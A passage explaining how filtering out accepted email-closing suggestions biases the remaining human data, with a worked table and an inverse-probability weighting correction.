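Filtering by writer is itself a selection. Suppose the email program's users send 600 routine messages and 400 personal ones. Left to themselves, they would close 70% of the routine messages and 20% of the personal ones formally, or 500 of the 1,000. They accept the program's suggestion in 80% of the routine messages and 20% of the personal ones, whatever they would have typed. The company drops every accepted closing and keeps the typed ones:

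| | Routine | Personal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Closings typed by the user | 120 | 320 | 440 |
| Formal closings among these | 84 | 64 | 148 |

The filtered data contain only human closings, but just 34% of them are formal, compared with the 50% that users would have chosen. This is because the filter removed most of the routine messages, where formal closings are common. Weighting can correct this if the company knows how likely users were to type the closing in each kind of message. Each typed closing then counts five times in a routine message and 1.25 times in a personal one, so the formal share becomes (84 × 5 + 64 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 50%. Weighting would fail, as it did for the recommender, if users accepted the suggestion in every routine message.
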